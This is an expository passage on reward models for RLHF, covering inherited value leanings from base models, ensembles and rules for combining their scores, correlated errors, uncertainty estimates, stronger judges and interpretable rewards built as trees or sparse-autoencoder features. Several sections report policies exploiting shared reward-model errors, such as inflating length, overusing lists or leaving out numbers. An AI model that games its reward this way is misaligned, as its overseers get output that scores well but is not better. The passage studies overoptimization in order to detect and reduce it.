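Preserving a trunk's useful features may also preserve biases that nobody chose. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search to look for them. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That is about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. The search covers every one-token answer, but it quickly becomes impractical for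 longer ones, because Llama 3 already has over 16 billion possible two-token answers.

The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' rankings differed. The reward models also overvalued common tokens, which may also be an effect of pretraining on text prediction.

In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured the difference between base models. They used ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from psychologists' lists of agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "friends").

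For the best thing, Llama-based models leaned towards agency and Gemma-based models towards communion, as in the matched training runs described earlier. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

The leanings are relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both groups of models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

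The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in 21 pairings. The implicit reward for turning the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

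### How far preference data reduced the gap

The ten open models differ in size, developer and training data, so comparing them can't establish on its own that the trunk is responsible. The matched training runs are better evidence. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed early, then leveled off about a third of the way through training, before closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap was smaller when there was more data. The earlier figure of roughly 100,000 comparisons comes from these runs. The choice of dataset made little difference.

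One reason may be that preference data include few comparisons between these values, such as independence against relationships. Those few pairs would have little weight in the fit, so the model's ranking of them would depend largely on the trunk's starting tendencies.

A reward model built on Qwen, another model family, leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and even 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap from the other two. In Yang and colleagues' published GRMs, the Llama–Gemma gap was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons. The language head may have preserved the original leanings along with the useful features. These models also had different training data, so confirming this would take matched runs with and without the text loss.

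Policies show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech to track how language models trade off competing values during reinforcement learning. The largest shifts in values came early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

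### From one word to a full response

One-word answers isolate a value because they differ in little else. Full responses also differ in accuracy, detail and tone, which may affect the score far more. The token search therefore shows that a leaning exists, but not how often it would change which of two full responses scores higher.

Two findings suggest that the trunk's influence extends further. Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for longer answers that score highly, using a method from jailbreaking research that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The answers they found showed similar patterns, although this kind of search may miss the highest-scoring ones. Malik and colleagues tested complete responses and found that reward models slightly but significantly prefer text written by their own base model or its relatives. This held when they separated the reward models by training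 data. However, the preference could be for familiar phrasing, so it is weak evidence about agency or communion.

A designer could test whether the base model affects which values a reward model favors by using pairs of equally good full responses. For example, if a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, one response could give more weight to independence and the other to family. The designer would score both with reward models that have different base models but are trained on the same preference data. If their choices differ systematically, the designer has to treat the choice of base model as a choice about values. Reward models from the same pretraining run may also share errors, which matters when a developer combines several of them.

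### Teaching the features first

A robot's designer can have a person teach the features instead of taking them from another task. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) does this with feature traces, which are paths along which a feature's value should keep falling. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away, without giving any numbers.

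A small network φ learns each feature from pairs of states on a path, using the Bradley-Terry loss with φ in place of the reward. A path of 31 states, the average length, provides 465 pairs. A second term in the loss pushes φ toward the same high value at the start of every path and the same low value at the end. The reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, r(s) = θ · φ(s), so with three features, only three weights remain to be learned from demonstrations or corrections.

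Bobu and colleagues compared this feature-first method with an end-to-end network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, using the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. The end-to-end network received more data points, but when the robot already knew two features and had to learn a third, the feature-first reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. When the robot had to learn everything, the end-to-end network produced equally good behaviour for a reward based only on height above the table, but worse behaviour when the reward combined two or three features.

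The advantage depends on good teaching. Twelve people who were new to the method taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features beat the end-to-end network when the reward was missing only one feature, but gave no reliable advantage when the whole reward was built from them. The comparison was demanding because the end-to-end network had expert demonstrations from a physical robot in both cases.

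Other parts of the set-up favoured the feature-first method. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that people taught. Feature traces also cover states that a good demonstration avoids, such as the arm hovering over the laptop. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the data rather than the structure. Giving the end-to-end network the same traces would help separate these effects. The linear form alone doesn't explain the gain, because a weighted sum of random features did worse than the end-to-end network.

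As with ArmoRM's fixed list of attributes, the reward can't depend on a feature that nobody has taught. Bobu and colleagues' robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably correcting something those features don't capture, and the robot asks for a new one. The person must then be able to show the new feature as a path, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible for something as abstract as comfort.

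## Combining several reward models

A reward model can give a confident score to a kind of response that its training data never contained, and the developer can't tell this from the score. One remedy is an ensemble, whose members can be separate reward models or several heads on one trunk. This design assumes that the members make different mistakes. If they do, averaging their scores cancels part of the error, and disagreement between them helps identify scores that shouldn't be trusted when training a policy. The members can disagree widely about a response even when people agree about it.

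### Three rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the members' scores. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The variance-penalized rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
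|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | **2.0** | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | **1.3** |

Each rule picks a different response. The worst-case rule correctly rejects B if the fifth member gave it a low score because it invents a source. But if that member is just unreliable on this topic, the rule discards the best response.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

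combined score = −β ln [average of exp(−r / β) over the members]

The formula describes an adversary who can shift weight from members that give high scores to members that give low ones, subject to a penalty scaled by β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For response B, the result is 1.78 when β = 10, −0.42 when β = 1 and −1.84 when β = 0.1.

If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). B's scores are far from normal, so a strong penalty pushes its combined score too low. With λ = 2, B gets −6, far below the lowest score any member gave it. Five members are also too few to estimate the variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimate at about 71%.

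Their paper, which is purely theoretical, also derives a Bayesian version that leaves out the risk of exploitation. In that version, uncertainty raises the combined score. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require penalizing disagreement, which is a precaution against a policy that exploits errors in the reward models.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each member's scores, so the worst-case and variance-penalized rules can give misleading results. Suppose one member scores three responses 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1. They agree on every comparison, but the variance for each response is 4, and the second member always gives the lower score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, give this as a reason to distrust the variance of ordinary ensembles. The extra loss term described in the first section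 reduces the problem.

### Early results with language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023 with ensembles of five reward models, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model on the same data. The members differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. Most had 44 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

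In best-of-n selection with clean labels, each rule improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, the improvement rose to about 75%. The mean rule overoptimized with the noisy labels, but the other two rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

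The noise in this experiment suited ensembles. Randomly flipped labels don't push all the members towards the same mistake, whereas a habit that many annotators share does.

*Helping or Herding?* used human comparisons and examined where the differences between ensemble members should come from. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times. They could then build ensembles of five models that had different pretraining seeds, or of five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

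With the largest reward models and the mean rule, the best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time when the members had different pretraining seeds. The figure was 87.3% for different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single models and least common with different pretraining seeds, where it appeared only with the smallest reward models. However, these results come from a judge trained on the same data as the members. There was more overoptimization according to the second judge, a prompted language model.

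The choice of rule mattered little here. Taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. These results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, perhaps because their noisy labels caused more accidental errors in individual members, which a cautious rule could guard against.

### Errors that every member shares

Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds did not remove every exploit. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out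 numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble moved in the same directions, so a cautious rule had no disagreement among the members to penalize. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from that boundary, where every member may extrapolate the same trend.

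### Several heads on one trunk

Five separate reward models take about five times as much memory and computation as one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead put three linear heads on one trunk, trained the trunk and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared this design with a single reward model and three separate ones. The reward models and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

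The single reward model led to overoptimization. The shared model with three heads and the three separate models reached similar gold rewards, averaged over three seeds. The shared model needed one pass over the training data, while the separate models needed three each, or nine in total. The comparison covers one dataset of instructions, many of which have a clear correct answer.

Such heads can weight features differently when those features always improve together in the training data. Suppose a frozen trunk represents each run of the cleaning robot as two numbers, the cups put away and the speed. In every training pair, the better run puts away one more cup and is one unit faster. Training raises a head's two weights by equal amounts until the better run scores 1 point higher, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value.

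| Head | Starting weights (cups, speed) | Final weights | Slow run, 3 cups | Fast run (speed 5), no cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Every head gives the fast run that tidies nothing the higher score, so all three rules choose it. The heads weight speed differently, but only by the small amount that remains from their random starting weights. If those starting weights were ten times as large, the lowest scores would be −1.5 for the slow run and −2.5 for the fast one, and the worst-case rule would correctly choose the slow run. The heads' starting weights therefore need to differ enough to outweigh their shared error, in a direction that the training data don't constrain.

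### Adapters and averaged weights

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between separate models and separate heads. The ensemble members share a frozen trunk, but each has its own added matrices. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) develops such ensembles because training several models independently takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also trains the adapters to differ, since the members may otherwise be too similar.

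Weight averaging combines several reward models into one, so only one model has to be run. In *WARM*, Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights. On a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model.

For linear heads on a frozen trunk, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. In deeper networks it may not. Suppose one member multiplies the number of cups by 2 and then by 0.5, and another multiplies it by 0.5 and then by 2. Both give 1 point per cup, but the averaged weights are 1.25 and 1.25, which give 1.56. Weight averaging works in practice because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay compatible. This rules out combining members with different pretraining seeds, although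 *Helping or Herding?* found that this kind of variety helped most. The averaged model also gives only one score, so the developer can't measure disagreement between members.

### Comparing uncertainty estimates directly

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty estimate to a reward:

- An ensemble of small multilayer heads on a frozen trunk, with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random start. In the example of the cleaning robot, such a penalty would preserve the heads' disagreement about speed.
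- An ensemble of LoRA adapters.
- An implicit reward model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the representation. Repeating this gives a sample of scores.
- A single Bayesian linear head, which calculates how uncertain its weights are. Its uncertainty is large for responses that differ from the others in ways the training pairs rarely did.

Each method gives a range for every score. If one response has a range of 0.7 to 1.3 and the other 0.4 to 0.6, the ranges don't overlap, so the comparison counts as confident. The main measure rewards confident correct comparisons and penalizes confident wrong ones. The experiments used three preference datasets for training, trunks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and RewardBench for testing.

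The Bayesian head did best in most settings but trailed the multilayer heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The trunk's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods with a frozen trunk improved considerably when the trunk came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. They did worse than the adapters and the dropout method when the trunk was a general language model. Larger trunks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

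*RewardUQ* does not train any policies, so its ranking may not predict which method best resists overoptimization. A frozen trunk already trained to predict reward gives all the heads a good starting point but also the same mistakes. A policy could exploit those mistakes even if the ranges are well calibrated on a benchmark.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty before the main experiments on overoptimization. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model to judge summaries, giving each member a new random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. They then used disagreement for active learning, selecting the comparisons to label next by how much the members disagreed. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no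 more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, they trained a model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure each ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the disagreement among its members. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so an ensemble's probabilities can be sensible overall even if its members' disagreement doesn't reliably identify the wrong ones.

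Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They pointed out that Christiano and colleagues' ensembles, which did not start from a pretrained language model, had made active learning more efficient in about three-quarters of their game and robot tasks. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several models, which *Helping or Herding?* later tried.

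### What an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If J members have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

A mean of independent errors has variance σ² divided by the number of members. The ensemble is therefore as good as this many independent members:

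effective size = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 members | 5 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 100.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the errors of the reward models in an ensemble have a correlation of 0.6, five models are as useful as 1.47 independent ones, and adding 95 more raises that figure by only 0.19. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are as useful as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6. A designer therefore gains more from finding one model that errs differently than from adding many similar ones.

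Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful because it selects responses that the ensemble overrates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the best of n responses is at most √(2v ln n), where v is the variance of the mean error. When each model's error has standard deviation σ = 1 and n = 16, this bound is 2.35 for a single model, 1.94 for five models with a correlation of 0.6 and 1.05 for five independent models. The bound excludes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, because that error doesn't change which response is selected.

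### Why agreement cannot rule out shared error

Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 2. Its true quality may be 2, in which case they are all correct, or −1, in which case each model overrates it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If we add any amount to a response's quality and subtract the same amount from every member's error, the scores don't change. The amount can differ between responses, so it can change which response is best. Determining which one is best therefore requires an outside measurement or an extra assumption about the errors.

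Disagreement measures a separate part of the error. Suppose each member's error is a shared part plus an individual part, all independent of one another. Here are two ensembles of five whose members have the same total error variance:

| Variance of shared part | Variance of individual part | Expected disagreement | Variance of mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

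The ensemble whose members disagree more has the more reliable mean score. Low disagreement is therefore a poor reason to trust an ensemble, but high disagreement on a particular response can still show that some members are wrong about it.

The outside measurement also has errors. If the developer uses a stronger judge as the standard, each mistake by the judge looks like a mistake that all the members share. For the first ensemble in the table, a judge with an error variance of 0.5 would raise the apparent variance of the mean error from 0.68 to 1.18 and lower the apparent effective size from 1.47 to 1.27.

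Two outside measures can correct this if their errors are independent. The developer multiplies the ensemble's error against one measure by its error against the other, then averages the products. The measures' own errors cancel on average, leaving the true variance. This worked in Afrin and Shihab's simulations. They recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a learned judge, because two similar language models may well share errors.

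### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also audited five real reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a reward model from the Llama family as the outside measure. Two small language models generated the responses.

An ensemble of four reward models, drawn from all three families, had an effective size of about 1.5. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes of 1.09 to 1.16. When picking the best of 32 responses from one of the language models, the ensemble of four overrated its chosen response by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single reward model. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62. Mistakes by the Llama-based judge probably make the effective sizes look too small, and the audit tested only one ensemble of four.

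A second audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. The researchers tested every combination of the five reward models on 32 answers per problem from a weak language model that was right only 3% of the time. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five picked a correct answer 12 times, and the reward model that had performed best on separate data did so 9 times. The other four rules, including worst-case and variance-penalized ones, picked a correct answer between 11 and 13 times, and none was distinguishable from the mean.

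The ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. It also overrated its choices less. But so few correct answers were available that the audit could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can use a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to get a second opinion instead of using it to lower the score. Xu and colleagues did this with a single pairwise reward model. When its uncertainty about a pair passed a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, judged the pair instead. The reward model's uncertainty grows with a comparison's distance from the training data. *Helping or Herding?* recommends this kind of estimate for future work because ordinary ensembles can be overconfident far from their data.

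| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The gains in policy training were smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with no judge. Results on a conversation benchmark were mixed.

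When the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a response, it could be sent to a judge. Penalizing the disagreement instead would discourage good but unfamiliar responses along with bad ones. But a judge that sees only the disputed responses won't correct mistakes when the models agree on a wrong score.

### Choosing members and checking them

A designer can put these findings into practice as follows:

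1. Choose members that differ before preference training begins. Two or three different base models are a better start than five seeds of one, though they will also bring different inherited values into the average. If only one trunk is affordable, separate heads or adapters may still reduce accidental errors.
2. For a known shortcut, vary the training data too. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) relabelled summary comparisons with a reward model, then trained five more reward models on samples in which the longer response won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the pairs. Members trained this way should disagree about length, which gives a cautious rule something to act on.
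3. Put the scores on a common scale. For each prompt, subtract the member's average score over a fixed set of responses, then divide by the member's typical spread within a prompt.
4. Collect outside measurements on responses that score highly after optimization, since those are the ones a policy will produce. Use exact checks where they exist and human judgements elsewhere. A second learned judge is not enough for open-ended tasks. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
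5. Calculate each member's errors against the outside measure, find their correlations and work out the effective size. Suppose members X and Y have an error correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with Z. If their errors are equally large, X and Z together are worth 1.67 independent members, and adding Y leaves the figure at 1.67. The designer can drop Y.
6. Start with the mean. Switch to a cautious rule only if it gives better results on the outside measure at the planned strength of optimization, and keep a small KL penalty in reinforcement learning.
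7. Have people read responses that every member scores highly, and compare their length, format and copying with the training data. Repeat this as the policy changes. A sample of this kind can expose a shared error but can't rule one out. Afrin and Shihab's formal guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of responses, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

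## Finding out what a trained reward model rewards

Reading high-scoring responses or searching for high-scoring tokens shows what a reward model scores highly, but not why. An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward model prints "care: 0.8" next to each total. That output is readable, but the number might track speed instead of care. ArmoRM's named attributes and a judge's written reasons are readable outputs of this kind. A mechanism is readable if a reviewer can follow the calculation, such as a rule that subtracts 2 whenever the robot touches a chair. A causal explanation is correct if it predicts what happens after a change. Under the chair rule, keeping the robot off the chair should raise the score by 2, and repainting the chair should not change it.

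### Rewards built as trees

A reward tree sorts each step of a run by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16. Each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns such trees from comparisons between runs. The method first estimates a total reward for each run and divides it evenly among the run's steps. A standard algorithm then chooses questions that separate steps with high shares from steps with low ones.

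With about 600 comparisons scripted from the true reward, the resulting policies matched those trained on the true reward in two of four tasks and came close in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method failed on two tasks. One was a driving task, where the tree rewarded reaching the goal but also wrongly penalized leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, so in most successful training runs it had simply driven forwards. Tien and colleagues found similar coincidental patterns in neural rewards, but here a reviewer could read the faulty rule directly from the tree.

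None of the trees trained on human comparisons contained a question about an action. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalizing from this result, but it suggests that a reward based only on states would have worked almost as well on these tasks.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance is lost when the reward model is a tree. They used three simulated aircraft tasks, 1,000 scripted comparisons and ten repeats. In the table, 0 means an agent did as well as one given the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than a random policy. A negative number means the learned reward worked better than the true one.

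| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase a turning jet | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Using trees instead of networks reduced the agents' performance only slightly on two tasks but more on the first, where the true reward is a simple linear function. A tree can only approximate a slope with flat steps, and an agent gets no extra reward for improving within a step. On the first and third tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did but still produced worse agents.

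The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves, few enough to read in full. It gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, as the true reward does, and the agent went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 runs. But the true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other jet, and the tree had no distance threshold below 43.3. Bewley and colleagues also traced one implausible leaf to a single time step in one of the best runs, where the step had received credit for what the rest of the run achieved.

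### Trees that read images

These trees need a list of meaningful measurements, which a camera image doesn't provide. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each yes-or-no question with a small learned function that sends an input left or right with some probability. The reward is then

r(x) = sum over leaves of P(leaf | x) × reward of the leaf

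Ordinary gradient training works because the leaf probabilities change smoothly. But this "soft" reward averages the rewards of all the leaves, weighted by probability, so a reviewer can't trace it to one path. A "hard" version uses only the most probable leaf. If two leaves have rewards of 0 and 1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the soft reward is 0.4 and the hard reward is 0.

Kalra and Brown first tried CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. The pole's angle and the cart's position both matter, but the learned tree split almost entirely on the angle. In the training runs, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. This suggests that a policy trained on the tree's reward would work from the usual starting point but fail near the end of the track.

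| Reward | Usual start | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, hard | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The neural reward had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown had to train a policy to discover it.

Explanations were less well supported on Atari games. In Beam Rider, one part of the tree gave no reward to frames with a yellow flash, which appears when the player either destroys an enemy or loses a life. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired, as they might if the reward discouraged destroying enemies. However, policies trained on a neural reward did the same. The evidence that the tree responded to the flash came from looking at the frames that each node sorted most strongly to one side. Editing the flash out of a frame and rescoring it would have been a better test.

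The trees also performed worse than the neural rewards. The best trees, both using the soft reward, scored 29 in Breakout and 95 in Beam Rider, compared with 49 and 255 for the neural reward. On small grids of handwritten digits, the hard trees reached 93% to 95% of the best possible return, while the neural rewards reached 98% to 99.5%. Kalra and Brown found the tree for the larger grid, which had 15 internal nodes, hard to interpret.

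### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Each number in a language model's hidden representation usually helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate those things. It turns the representation into a much longer list of features, sets all but a few to zero, and learns to rebuild the original from those few. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on such features. They trained the autoencoder on general text, using the middle layer of a Llama model, then discarded the later layers and put a linear head on the features:

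z = TopK(W(x − b)), r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here x is the hidden representation of the last token, W and b are the autoencoder's frozen weights, and TopK keeps the K largest values. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gives about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Preference training changes the head and the remaining layers of the trunk. If a feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it lowers the score by 0.6.

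| Reward model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 |
| SARM with an autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM with a random encoder of the same size | 68.4 |
| Skywork, ordinary head, 7.5 billion parameters | 71.8 |

The random encoder's lower score shows that the pretrained features help. The comparison with Skywork, an open reward model, is weaker evidence. About two-thirds of SARM's lead comes from the section where several answers are equally correct. A better baseline would be an ordinary head on the same shortened trunk, trained on the same data.

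The feature descriptions also need checking. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write them from text that activates each feature. It described one feature with a positive weight as being about communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the three examples shown is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so a policy could earn that feature's reward by being polite.

To test whether they could control the model's scores, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose clearly, and the distribution of all other scores barely moved. Some of this follows from the equation, since multiplying a weight by c changes a score by exactly (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ. The test therefore shows that the feature is active mostly on safe answers, but not that safety activates it or that a policy trained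 on the new scores would be safer.

### Features that predict what training data teach

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study ordinary reward models without rebuilding them. They trained the reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 features with the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

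They then ranked the training pairs by these features, flipped the labels of the pairs with the strongest safety contrast, and trained new reward models. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model after flipping 5% of the labels.

| Labels flipped | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the reward model's score gaps | 81.1 | 54.5 |
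| Chosen by the safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels by this method lowered safety accuracy to 86.9. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety contrast raised it to 96.5. The features identify which pairs the reward model learns about safety from. But Shi and colleagues changed the data without changing the features, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model used those features to compute its scores.

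### Contribution and causal effect

An ordinary reward model with a linear head also allows an exact accounting. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total, and the head reads the final total:

r = w · (embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs) + b

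The head is linear, so w can multiply each output separately, and the results add up to the score. (A normalization step rescales the total before the head reads it, so each part needs the same rescaling.)

A part's contribution to the score can differ greatly from its causal effect. Suppose part E of the cleaning robot's network recognizes stains but adds nothing to the score directly. Part L reads E's output and adds 2. Part M adds 1, but removing it leaves the score unchanged because L then adds 3 instead of 2.

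| Part | Contribution | Drop in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 |
| M | 1 | 0 |

The contributions correctly add up to the score of 3, but they suggest that M matters and E doesn't.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents an open-source library that calculates both quantities, and applies it to the single-score Skywork model and to ArmoRM. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model, grouped by whether they concern helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. For each group, Nadaf listed the ten blocks that most often made large contributions, then measured the overlap between two lists as the number of blocks in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.88 for Skywork, which means two lists typically shared nine or ten blocks. For ArmoRM the averages were 0.50 to 0.58, or about seven shared blocks.

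Nadaf connects this difference to ArmoRM's separate attribute outputs. But ArmoRM's trunk came from a single-score model and stayed frozen while the attribute heads were trained, so training those heads can't have caused the trunk to use different blocks for different qualities. The library also analyzes ArmoRM using the plain average of its 19 attribute directions. This average ignores the gate, so an attribute that the gate has switched off for a prompt counts as much as the one that determines the score.

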